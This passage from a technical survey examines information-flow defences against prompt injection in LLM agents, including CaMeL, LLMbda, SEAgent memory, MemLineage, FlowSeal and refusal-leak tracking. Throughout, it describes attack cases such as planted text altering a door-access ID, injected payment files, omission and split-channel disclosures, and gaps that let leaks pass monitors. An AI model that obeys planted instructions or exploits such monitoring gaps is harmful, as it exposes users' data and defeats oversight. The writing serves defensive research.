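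The absence of successful attacks depends on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data. AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of its attacks used that field. A company can't do this because it doesn't know which fields an attacker will use, and the planner would read any field wrongly marked as trusted. Costa and colleagues also didn't test constrained answers, which most AgentDojo tasks don't need.

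### CaMeL: writing the program first

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its workings and extend it. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice errand, the program might look like this:

```python
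message = read_message()
address = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the supplier's address in: {message}", EmailAddress)
invoice = read_invoice()
total = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the total in: {invoice}", Amount)
send_email(address, total)
```

The function `query_ai_assistant` calls the quarantined model and requires an answer of the given type. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and builds a data flow graph in which `read_message` leads to the recipient and `read_invoice` leads to the text. The planner wrote the names `address` and `total` before either had a value.

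The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value, which record the value's sources and who may read it. The address's sources include `read_message`, and the total may be read by the company's staff. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the arguments and their capabilities. A policy that requires an email's recipient to be allowed to read its contents would block sending the total to the supplier until somebody granted an exception.

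Since the program exists before any tool runs, a checker can examine it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate it into a finite-state machine, a map of every step and branch it could take, and test rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on tainted data. If a plan fails, the checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try to repair the plan. A similar rule for email recipients would reject the invoice program before it opened the message. The planner could not repair that program while the message remained the only source of the address. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

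### The run that an argument hijacked

Ji and colleagues report that they bypassed CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let his daughter in and said her ID was in the latest message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the front door. But an attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID, so CaMeL granted access to the attacker.

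The planted text changed an argument but not the plan, and CaMeL without policies does not protect against this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, distinguish control-flow integrity, which confines a run to the paths in the plan, from the policies, which protect the data that passes along those paths. They ran CaMeL without policies in their experiments and treated it as guaranteeing only control-flow integrity.

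Ji and colleagues describe the plan and the altered ID but mention no policy for the door tool. Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies for the tools in use, and this tool came from the researchers' own scenario, so most likely no policy restricted where the ID could come from. A rule requiring a trusted source would have blocked the call, since the interpreter records that the ID came from a message. But that rule would also have kept the daughter out, so this case too needs an independent record, such as a list of family members.

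The attack therefore shows what a correct plan fails to protect, but it is weak evidence against CaMeL's policies. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found a fault in how CaMeL implements those policies. The interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into text. If the plan had built the ID that way, even a rule requiring a trusted source could have accepted it.

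### What CaMeL's policies cost

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. They ran 16 tasks three times each without attacks, then again with nine different injections. The table excludes the attack runs that didn't finish.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
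| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the few attacks that still succeeded but cut task completion by nearly half, though the size of that cut is uncertain because there were only 16 distinct tasks. The low attack success rate without policies is also limited evidence of security, because about two-thirds of the combinations of task and injection required a tool call or file that the plan would never include. The plan alone blocks these attacks, so they don't test the effect of altered tool-call arguments.

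Two of the five successes came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't read the file, so it wrote a program that would look up each instruction and call the matching tool. The contents of the untrusted file then determined which tools the program called. Keeping text away from the planner doesn't help if the planner writes a program that follows instructions in that text.

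Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One exploited a similar instruction to pay whatever a document said, and CaMeL's designers consider such attacks outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack.

### A proof that covers the whole program

FIDES and CaMeL both leave some implicit flows untracked. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the content of tool calls but not what an observer could learn from which calls the agent makes. CaMeL tracks some of these flows but misses others. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets `rich` to true and changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. It then sends an email if `rich` is true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so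 the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret. The program then sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high.

CaMeL also has a retry loop outside its interpreter. If a plan fails, the planner receives an error message and writes a new plan, but the new run starts without the labels of the data that caused the error. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

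Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language, to close such gaps. Every value has a label, as does the conversation with the model. The interpreter also tracks the label of the decisions that led to the current step. Programs can copy a conversation for a side task or clear it, so a developer can build a quarantined model from ordinary commands. The interpreter stops any program that tries to change a public conversation based on a secret.

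Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that behave randomly and may never finish. Take two runs that differ only in hidden data, here the untrusted inputs, and let $\mu_0(q)$ and $\mu_1(q)$ be their probabilities of the visible (trusted) outcome $q$. They may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. The theorem states that a single set of probabilities $\omega(q)$, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome. It follows that

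$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu_0(q)-\mu_1(q)| \le \frac{d_0+d_1}{2},$$

where $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the probabilities that each run doesn't finish. If all runs finish, the hidden data have no effect on the visible outcomes. If 4% fail to finish in both cases, the two distributions can differ by at most 4 percentage points. A run that a label check stops also counts as unfinished, so the theorem still permits a small leak through refusals.

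Noninterference is too strict for tasks like the invoice errand, so LLMbda has an `endorse` command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the guarantee for secrets. In the invoice errand, a program could endorse the address so that `send_email` accepts it, but the total would remain private until the program declassified it separately.

Garby and colleagues checked both the proofs and the interpreter that calls the model by computer. The guarantee still depends on correct labels and on a check in every sensitive tool. In the proofs, tools are also part of the program, whereas a real bank or mail server is outside it.

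They then wrote an agent in LLMbda called Randori, whose planner tests its program on made-up data before running it for real. The planner may also endorse data, but must decide to do so before seeing anything from outside. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies, but the results aren't directly comparable because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models, both by replacing a payment file that the user had told the agent to follow. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

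### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

Hiding text works best when the planner can choose the steps without reading it. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response, with variables in place of hidden values, would solve it whatever the data contained. The invoice task is data independent because its steps are the same for every address. For "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", the list determines which tools the agent needs, so the task is not data independent.

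By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. For some of these tasks, the planner needs only a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. For others it has to read the text, and the policy may then block the action the user wanted. In one banking task, the agent has to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged the transactions by their visible amounts and dates, ignored the hidden descriptions and changed the password. This broke no policy and counted as a success, but a careful person would have read the descriptions before deciding.

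CaMeL can put branches into its program in advance, which helps when the planner can predict what might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo plans, and roughly half of the steps are fallbacks that go unused in any given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance. An attacker can also exploit the branches by using a false image on the screen to mislead the model that interprets it, which sends the run down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. The proposed defence compares the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and has several models interpret the screenshot.

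### Microsoft's prototypes

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* described how its researchers were adding these methods to working products. The researchers use spare fields in MCP messages to send labels with tool results and policies with tool descriptions. GitHub's MCP server can now label text from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and text from private ones as private and trusted. Treating all text from private repositories as trusted is a strong assumption, since a private repository may contain a customer's email or code copied from a stranger.

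GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for these labels. It keeps one label for its whole context and updates that label after each tool result, which is conservative propagation without hiding. It enforces policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools and doesn't yet support other servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, can also hide untrusted results in variables, query a quarantined model, and either block a forbidden call or ask a person to approve it.

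Microsoft gives an example in which confidentiality labels prevent a mistake without any attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who wants to know them. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the label

$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\},$$

so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would include him and the reply could go.

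The post doesn't report how often the prototypes block legitimate work or miss an attack. If a server doesn't provide labels, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function to label them, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft suggests inferring cautious labels instead, by treating results from tools that reach the outside world as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. An inbox meets both conditions, so the supplier's address would be labeled private as well as untrusted, even though the supplier already knows it.

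## Carrying labels across sessions and between agents

A monitor's graph usually covers a single run, but the information in it can last much longer. The assistant may keep Monday's message in its context, save the supplier's address as a note, or give the invoice total to another agent. Unless the labels are kept with the text, Tuesday's graph will contain the address without any record of where it came from.

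### What to clear between requests

SEAgent starts a new round for each user request, and Ji and colleagues describe two ways to get the boundary between rounds wrong.

One option is to keep both the graph and the agent's context. If the user searches the web in one round and asks for a photo later, the graph links the search results to the photo, and the monitor flags an ordinary request as an attack. An email about lunch would likewise appear to depend on yesterday's message from the supplier. The old message is still in the context and could influence the agent, so the link isn't strictly false, but a monitor that raised such alarms all day would be useless.

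The other is to clear the graph but keep the context. Suppose a search result contains a planted instruction telling the agent to grant access to the user's location at the next request. The agent does nothing suspicious in the first round and follows the instruction in the second. The new graph contains no web search, so no rule about untrusted sources applies.

SEAgent clears both, then restores only what the new request needs. Its memory component, SEMemory, keeps a numbered list of entries $(k, c_k, v_k)$. Here $c_k$ is the text of a user's request, a tool's result or a database passage, and $v_k$ is the user, tool or database that it came from. When user $u$ sends agent $a$ a new request, a language model reads the request and the list, and returns a set $K$ of entry numbers. SEMemory copies those entries into the agent's context and starts the graph with

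$$V_0 = \{u, a\} \cup \{v_k : k \in K\}, \quad E_0 = \{(u, a)\} \cup \{(v_k, a) : k \in K\}.$$

Suppose the user asks on Tuesday to send the same total to the supplier again. The model should select Monday's message and invoice, so the graph starts with edges from `read_message` and `read_invoice` to the assistant, even though neither tool has run on Tuesday. For the lunch email, the model should select nothing from Monday, so the graph starts with no edges from Monday's tool calls.

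Because the model returns only numbers, it can't reword an entry or add to it. Ji and colleagues argue that recalling an entry is therefore equivalent to repeating the original event. They conclude that SEMemory adds no new attack route, because a poisoned entry must have come from a user, a tool or a database, and SEAgent already has a defence for each.

That conclusion concerns how planted text gets in, but the restored graph can still lack part of the text's route. SEMemory restores one edge per entry, from the immediate origin to the agent. Suppose Monday's message contained only a name, which the assistant looked up in the company's contacts. Monday's graph has a path from the message through the assistant to the contacts tool. If the model selects only the contacts entry on Tuesday, the graph shows an address from a trusted tool but not the message. Storing each entry with the join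 of the labels upstream of it would close this gap, but the labels would be more restrictive.

The selecting model also reads every entry, including any planted text. Such text might make the model select an outdated address for the supplier instead of the current one. If the model didn't also select the entry containing the planted text, that entry would influence the email without having an edge in the graph. Ji and colleagues treat this as another form of poisoning the list, but they didn't test attacks spread over several rounds.

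SEMemory keeps separate lists for each agent and each user, which stops one user's history from entering another's context. Information can still pass between users through tools. In the smart home from the CaMeL attack, a guest leaves a message and the owner's agent reads it, so the protection depends on the message tool's label. The list also has no entry type for messages between agents, so a mail agent that received the total from the assistant on Monday would have no record of it on Tuesday.

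SEMemory's effect on performance is hard to judge. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use in conversations, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% without SEAgent to 68.3% with it. It fell from 74.4% to 50.0% for tasks with two tools, but rose for tasks with one tool and for tasks with three or more. SEAgent's percentages would fit a sample of only 41 tasks (14 of 18 correct with one tool, 7 of 14 with two, and 7 of 9 with three or more). If the sample was that small, much of this variation could be chance. Token use rose by about a third because SEMemory's instructions add a fixed number of tokens and the conversations were short.

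Token use fell by 32% on the travel tasks and 39% on the mortgage tasks of the AWS Benchmark, where several agents work together over a longer conversation. The agents also met slightly more of their goals on the travel tasks and clearly more on the mortgage tasks, but needed up to 17% more messages from the user. Ji and colleagues applied no labels or policies in this test, so it measures only the memory component, not the defence. They expect larger reductions in longer conversations, because an ordinary agent rereads its whole history at every step. However, the selecting model in SEMemory, as they define it, also takes the whole list as input, so its input grows too.

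### Storing labels with the text

When an agent saves an item to memory, NeuroTaint, the offline auditor, adds the current labels to the item's metadata in the memory store. It also saves the whole graph to disk at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next. When the agent retrieves the item, NeuroTaint restores the labels but reports nothing until a sink call, when it runs its usual tests for copied content and changed decisions.

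Cai and colleagues illustrate this with Mem0, a memory library for agents. In the first session, an agent stores a project's confidential revenue forecast. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes the figure in the report. A monitor that covers only the second session cannot connect the figure to its source. NeuroTaint restores the label and traces the figure back to the original document.

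The Mem0 scenarios cover several kinds of flow. NeuroTaint found seven of the ten flows in them, its lowest recall on any of the 20 frameworks, and raised no false alarms there. FIDES found four. Across the whole benchmark, NeuroTaint missed only two of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, so at least one of its three Mem0 misses was of another kind. FIDES missed 25 of the 30.

Storing labels is harder when the agent saves its own summary of what it read. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) consider an attacker who plants harmless-looking pieces of text in several sources and waits for the agent to combine them and save the result under its own name. A digital signature on that entry proves that the agent wrote it but doesn't show where the content came from.

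MemLineage therefore records which earlier entries influenced each new one and gives every link a weight. An entry inherits an untrusted label if every link on some path from an untrusted source has a weight at or above a threshold. The estimated influence may shrink each time the agent rewrites the text. Ouyang and Hou model this with the weight

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

for the $K$th link. The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.30 the text loses its untrusted label at the fifth rewriting. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five. A lower threshold also lets weaker links pass on the label, and at zero the rule becomes conservative propagation over everything the agent retrieved.

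In a scripted test with no language model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. The decay formula is also an assumption, so a real agent could need a quite different threshold.

The label should be stored where the agent can't rewrite it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps each memory's source and trust level in system metadata and ignores any statement about them in the memory's text. Otherwise, a summary that began "the user confirmed this address" could be given a higher trust level because of that claim.

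*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) also hides stored values from the planner. For example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. SPA stores the value, its label and a description of what the value represents, but shows the planner only the description. The planner can therefore reuse the invoice without reading the instruction. SPA checks the plan against the stored label before running it. If payments require trusted input, SPA rejects the plan because the account number came from an untrusted source.

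To test this, Girrens and Wang split 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When an earlier step had stored a result, later steps retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% of the time with them. If results that the earlier step failed to store count as misses, the figures are 80.1% and 73.4%. Hiding the text therefore didn't prevent most reuse, but the label checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because legitimate plans passed untrusted results to tools that required trusted input.

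In this test, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the planner could read every stored value and SPA checked no labels, so the checks had little to prevent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used barely tests delayed instructions.

A stored history also helps after an attack. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that defences usually check memories only when an agent writes them, and that no method guarantees that deleting an entry removes its influence. If the assistant saved a false address last week, it may since have copied the address into summaries and sent it to the mail agent. An analyst can find these copies by following the derivation edges forward from the bad entry, if the other agents kept the same records.

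### How labels spread through a group of agents

Persistent labels make label creep worse, because starting a new session no longer removes them. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory item separately, instead of giving the whole session the most restrictive label of any item in it. A private note then has no effect on a task that never reads it. But once an agent reads the note, conservative propagation spreads the private label as before.

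*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this spread depends on which agents can talk to each other. It represents a task $\tau$ as a graph of tool calls, with an edge from one call to another if the second needs the first one's output. A separate graph $G$ shows which agents can communicate. If two agents have no direct connection, a result travels along the shortest path between them. Every agent on the way reads the result and takes its label, and no agent ever loses a label.

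Gregory and colleagues define the utility loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau, G) = \frac{\text{number of high-sensitivity tool calls}}{\text{total number of tool calls}}.$$

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces private data or if the agent making it already has the private label. To separate the effect of the connections from that of the task, they compare each arrangement with a baseline, $G_{\min}$, which directly connects exactly those agents that need each other's results:

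$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{excess}}(\tau, G) = \mathcal{L}(\tau, G) - \mathcal{L}(\tau, G_{\min}).$$

The following example compares a mesh, where every agent can contact every other, with a star, where all messages go through an additional agent at the centre. Suppose five agents make one tool call each. The finance agent reads an invoice, which is the only private data in the example, the inbox agent reads the supplier's message, and the mail agent uses both results to send an email. Then the search agent looks up an exchange rate, and the website agent uses it to update a public price list.

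| Tool call | Agent's label in the mesh | Agent's label in the star |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | private | private |
| Read the message | public | public |
| Send the email | private | private |
| Look up the exchange rate | public | public |
| Update the public price list | public | private |

In the mesh, the exchange rate goes directly to the website agent, and the loss is $2/5 = 0.4$. In the star, the central agent has already handled the invoice total, so it passes on the private label along with the exchange rate. The loss rises to $3/5 = 0.6$. The baseline also has a loss of 0.4, so the star's excess loss is 0.2. A strict monitor would block the price list update even though it contains nothing from the invoice.

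Updating the price list before reading the invoice would avoid the problem in the star topology. A central agent that forwards results without reading them, much as FIDES's planner handles variables, would also avoid it, but the central agent in the simulation reads everything it forwards.

Gregory and colleagues simulated mesh, star and ring networks, a hierarchy with managers, and five random networks. Most tests used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. With five agents and four private calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the baseline.

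Denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible connections, tended to have smaller losses, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across only nine networks. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much smaller the losses were. In the example with four private calls, the mesh and the star differed by about 5 points.

More agents also reduced the loss, because each has its own context. If 10 private calls go to agents at random, the expected number of agents that make at least one is

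$$n\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{10}\right).$$

That is about 4.5 of 5 agents, but only 8 of 20. However, a mesh has $n(n-1)/2$ connections, so going from 5 to 20 agents raises the number from 10 to 190, compared with 5 to 20 for a star. Gregory and colleagues use the number of connections as a proxy for monitoring effort. This makes sense if each connection needs its own rules, but is less convincing if all messages pass through one program that can check them. They suggest sparser random networks as a compromise. If each connection is present with 30% probability, 20 agents would have 57 connections on average.

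Grouping the private tools in a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement. The excess loss over the baseline rose in the star, ring and hierarchy, but only because the baseline's loss fell by more than theirs. A company could give one finance agent all the tools that read invoices and payroll, so that the other agents start without private labels. That agent should preferably not both read strangers' messages and send email, because with its access to private data, this would complete the lethal trifecta.

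These results come from a simulation with two labels, no language model and no declassification. It counts private calls rather than blocked ones, so it includes harmless calls, such as the finance agent reading a second invoice. It is therefore better evidence about which arrangements spread labels than about how much work a real company would lose.

### When to relax a label

The email to the supplier is labeled private even in the mesh, so rearranging the agents can't make the errand comply with a strict policy. Someone has to relax a label for the errand to go ahead, and the consequences depend largely on how long that decision stays in effect.

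Relaxing the label of a stored value has the widest effect. Suppose the user approves the address on Monday and the assistant saves it as trusted. Any agent that retrieves the address, in that session or a later one, can then rely on it, including an agent that makes payments. If the user only glanced at the address and missed an error, the error can affect every later use of the supplier's address, not just one email.

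Approving a route is also risky. When SEAgent prompts the user about a call, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception for that exact flow. In the invoice errand, that exception would also cover a hijacked email. SEAgent's rules can test a tool's arguments, so a developer could limit the exception to the supplier's address.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a much narrower approval that works once and applies only to a particular agent, sink, text and set of source versions. If the email changes after the user approves it, the approval no longer applies. The disadvantage is that the user has to approve every invoice.

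A language model could make these decisions instead. *GIF* tests a model that allows or denies each action after seeing the estimated flows, because influence alone doesn't show harm. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also uses a content checker to decide whether private records may go to an unknown recipient. But an attacker may be able to mislead a model that reads planted text. *Agent libOS* therefore lets classifiers block an action or refer it to someone else, but not approve it. *SafeFlow* (2026) likewise doesn't let a model's explanation authorize a release on its own. Under these rules, a model that wrongly judges an email safe can't release it, but a model that blocks too much can still delay legitimate work.

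For integrity, Girrens and Wang suggest raising a value's trust level only after an explicit check and only for a limited purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes using authenticated sources, such as signed documentation, to justify narrower labels. A signature would help against a stranger posing as the supplier, but not against an attacker who had taken over the supplier's account. The paper also considers graded labels that measure how much information an output carries about its inputs. These would let an agent release a harmless trace of private data, but the amount of information is a poor measure of the damage it can do, since even something as short as a bank account number can do a lot.

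A monitor also needs a rule for values with several possible sources. If the supplier's address is in both the contacts and the message, and the agent doesn't say which it used, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* treats the address as coming from the less trusted source. This stops an attacker from using an unrelated memory to make a value look trusted. But it could also let a stranger make a good address look untrusted by mentioning it, so the agent should record which stored entry it used.

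For a monthly invoice, a standing permission could be a reasonable compromise. The user would allow the assistant to send only the total, and only to the address in the supplier's file, until somebody changes that file. The stored message would stay untrusted and the invoice private, so the permission would not let an agent use either for anything else.

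## Flows that leave no edge in the graph

A standing permission to send only the total controls what goes into the supplier's email. It has no effect on information that leaves by a route the graph doesn't contain. The table sorts four such cases by what is missing:

| What happens | What the graph contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor refuses a call, and a later call reveals what the refusal implied | The later call | A link from the refusal to that call |
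| An agent reveals a fact by leaving something unchanged | The edit, which contains no private text | A link from the private record to the choice of edit |
| A request arrives on one channel and the agent releases the data on another | Both events | A link between them |
| Agents exchange data through a service that nobody monitors | The agents | The transfer itself |

### What a refusal gives away

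Suppose a planted message gets the invoice assistant to request a file about a planned legal claim against the supplier. The monitor denies the request, and the error message says the file is restricted. The assistant then emails the total to the supplier and mentions that the company has a restricted file about a claim. No text from the file reached the assistant, but the supplier now knows the file exists.

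Chinaei calls this causality laundering and defines it by four conditions:

- The monitor refuses an action $a_d$.
- A later action $a_s$ has an effect that can be observed from outside.
- No path of returned data leads from $a_d$ to $a_s$.
- The agent would have acted differently if it hadn't attempted $a_d$ or hadn't learned of the refusal.

A graph of completed calls misses the leak because a refused call returns no data for a later call to use. SEAgent keeps a node for a blocked call, but that node has no edge back to the agent.

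A single refusal usually reveals little, but an attacker who gets an agent to try ten files could learn up to ten bits from which attempts succeed, and so begin to map what the company protects. The agent could also make the link between the refusal and the email harder to spot by placing a harmless call between them, such as a calculation that turns the outcome into a number. Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them. So agents can draw conclusions from refusals, though the experiment doesn't show that attackers have exploited this ability.

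### How ARM records refusals

When ARM refuses a call, it adds a node for the refused action, with the tool, the arguments and the reason. It then draws an edge from this node to whatever call comes next:

$$\text{refused call} \xrightarrow{\text{counterfactual}} \text{next call}$$

The edge means that the next call might have been different without the refusal. ARM infers this from the order of events rather than testing it, which would require rerunning the agent. Before allowing a call, ARM searches for a path to it that includes a counterfactual edge, and refuses the call if it finds one.

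In Chinaei's test, an agent tried to read a protected system file and then tried to send an email saying that the file existed. ARM blocked the email, but the simpler check used for comparison allowed it. ARM's checks each take less than a millisecond, so they add almost no time to a typical model call, which takes from 100 milliseconds to several seconds. Chinaei hasn't tested the rule at scale with a frontier model running the agent.

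The test is also a poor example of a leak. ARM refused to read the file because of its path, before contacting the server, so it would have refused even if the file hadn't existed. The refusal revealed at most that the monitor protects that path. The test does show that the new edge works as designed.

In the legal claim example, information leaks only if the monitor responds differently to a restricted file and a missing one. A developer could therefore use the same error message for both. This takes less work than tracking the consequences of each refusal, although an agent could still learn something from which requests succeed.

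Linking a refusal to the next call also causes false alarms. Suppose the assistant mistypes the supplier's address, the monitor refuses the email, and the assistant corrects the address. The corrected email is the next call, so ARM blocks it. In the printed algorithm, that second refusal creates another node with an edge to the following call, so one refusal could block every later call in the run. But Chinaei warns that ARM can miss a leak that takes several calls, which implies that some calls succeed after a refusal. The prototype may therefore behave differently from the printed algorithm. Chinaei suggests adjustable time windows as one refinement.

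Another option is to treat the refusal message as data and give it the same label as the data the agent requested. Under conservative propagation, everything the assistant wrote afterwards would be labeled private, however many calls came in between. This would catch delayed leaks but increase label creep. For the invoice errand, the permission to send only the total is even simpler, because it rules out the extra sentence about the claim wherever that sentence came from.

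### Omissions and split channels

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* studies agents that hold someone's private records and deal with outsiders who aren't entitled to see them. The outsiders ask for what looks like ordinary work, in messages or in documents they share, and the agent fails to recognise that doing it would disclose private information.

In one attack, an outsider gives the agent a list of true and false statements about a person and asks it to remove the errors. The agent deletes the false statements, so the outsider learns that the remaining ones are true. A search for copied or reworded content finds nothing, because the deleted text matches no record.

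Another attack splits the exchange between two channels. The agent receives a request by email and sends a reply that reveals nothing private, then releases the private details in a shared document. A defence that tracks consent within each conversation may not link the request to the disclosure. A third attack presents the disclosure as a contribution to a joint document. This attack does leave an ordinary edge from the agent to the document, but the agent doesn't treat the contribution as a disclosure.

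The researchers tried these attacks on several existing defences, including two sets of instructions produced by an earlier automated search. One tells the agent to verify consent. The other requires the agent to ask the record's owner for consent and wait for an authenticated reply. The table compares them with FlowSeal, the paper's own defence. The first three rows give the percentage of sensitive items that leaked, and the last gives the percentage of harmless tasks the agent completed.

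| | Consent instructions | Strict consent procedure | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 54.7 | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Split channels | 13.3 | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| Joint document | 31.8 | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9 | 44.7 | 72.4 |

The strict procedure leaked more than the simpler instructions in all three attacks, even though it had kept leakage between 1.9% and 3.0% against attacks from the earlier search. The procedure begins when the agent recognises a request for information, and these attacks are designed to keep the agent from recognising one.

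### How FlowSeal checks a release

FlowSeal takes the decision about when to check away from the agent. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, FlowSeal registers each private record with an ownership label, which states whose record it is and who may receive it. These labels can come from email sender fields and document access lists, or the owner can supply them.
2. An interceptor, which is ordinary code, handles every tool call. When the agent reads something, the interceptor scans the result for registered records. A summary of several records inherits the restrictions on all of them.
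3. When the agent writes or shares something, the interceptor checks the destination. It allows recipients the owner trusts and blocks those on a blacklist.
4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and answers only "safe" or "blocked".

The agent can also ask the owner for permission to share particular records. If the owner agrees, FlowSeal authorizes the recipient for those records.

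FlowSeal treats all registered records as possible sources, so it doesn't need to find an edge from a record to an edit. This is close to conservative propagation, with a model used to decide when to relax the label. Splitting the exchange doesn't avoid the check, because FlowSeal checks the write wherever the request came from.

Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defences. The highest leakage rate came from a set of conversations in which outsiders tried to extract private details. In one, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered, so the release check had nothing to compare it with.

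The harmless tasks asked only for things like general advice and never required private data. The researchers also ran a test in which the recipient had a legitimate reason to receive the records and the owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal released only 32.7% of these records, while the four other defences released between 61.0% and 85.6%. The researchers attribute this to agents asking for consent less often with FlowSeal, 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01. That can't fully explain the gap, because agents using FlowSeal asked about a quarter less often but released roughly half as much as those using the next most cautious defence. This result matters more than the 72.4% for an assistant whose job is to send an invoice total to a supplier.

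### A model still makes the final decision

The paper proves that no protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the release check makes a mistake. The system therefore depends heavily on that check. In experiments that forced the check to approve everything, leakage in the joint-document attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When the check was forced to block everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

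Leakage was still 1.3% when the check blocked everything, which shouldn't be possible if the interceptor covers every write. Some data may have bypassed the interceptor, or the language model that scored the runs may have made mistakes. Replacing the scoring model changed FlowSeal's measured leakage in this attack from 0.5% to 0.8% or 1.0%, so differences this small are weak evidence.

The release check has an easier task than the agent. It compares records with a proposed text and doesn't read the conversation, so an outsider can't manipulate it directly but can still influence the text it checks. According to the paper, the check sometimes misses private facts that the agent has reworded and sometimes blocks harmless text that only mentions a record by name.

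The checking model's answers can also be inconsistent. In one example, the agent rewrote a passage more vaguely and submitted it to the checking model, which classified it as safe. When the agent then tried to write to the shared page, the interceptor blocked the write, although both checks use the same model.

Inconsistency matters because FlowSeal lets the agent try again after a refusal. If the check wrongly approved 2% of attempts and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten attempts would be

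$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

The measured leak rates already include retries, but a more persistent agent could retry more often. ARM's rule would block the next attempt automatically, but it would also block an agent that had asked the owner for permission after the refusal.

FlowSeal also checks each write separately. The paper notes that an agent could split one private fact across several writes that each look harmless. A graph could help because it records what the agent has already sent to each destination, so FlowSeal could check each new write together with the earlier ones.

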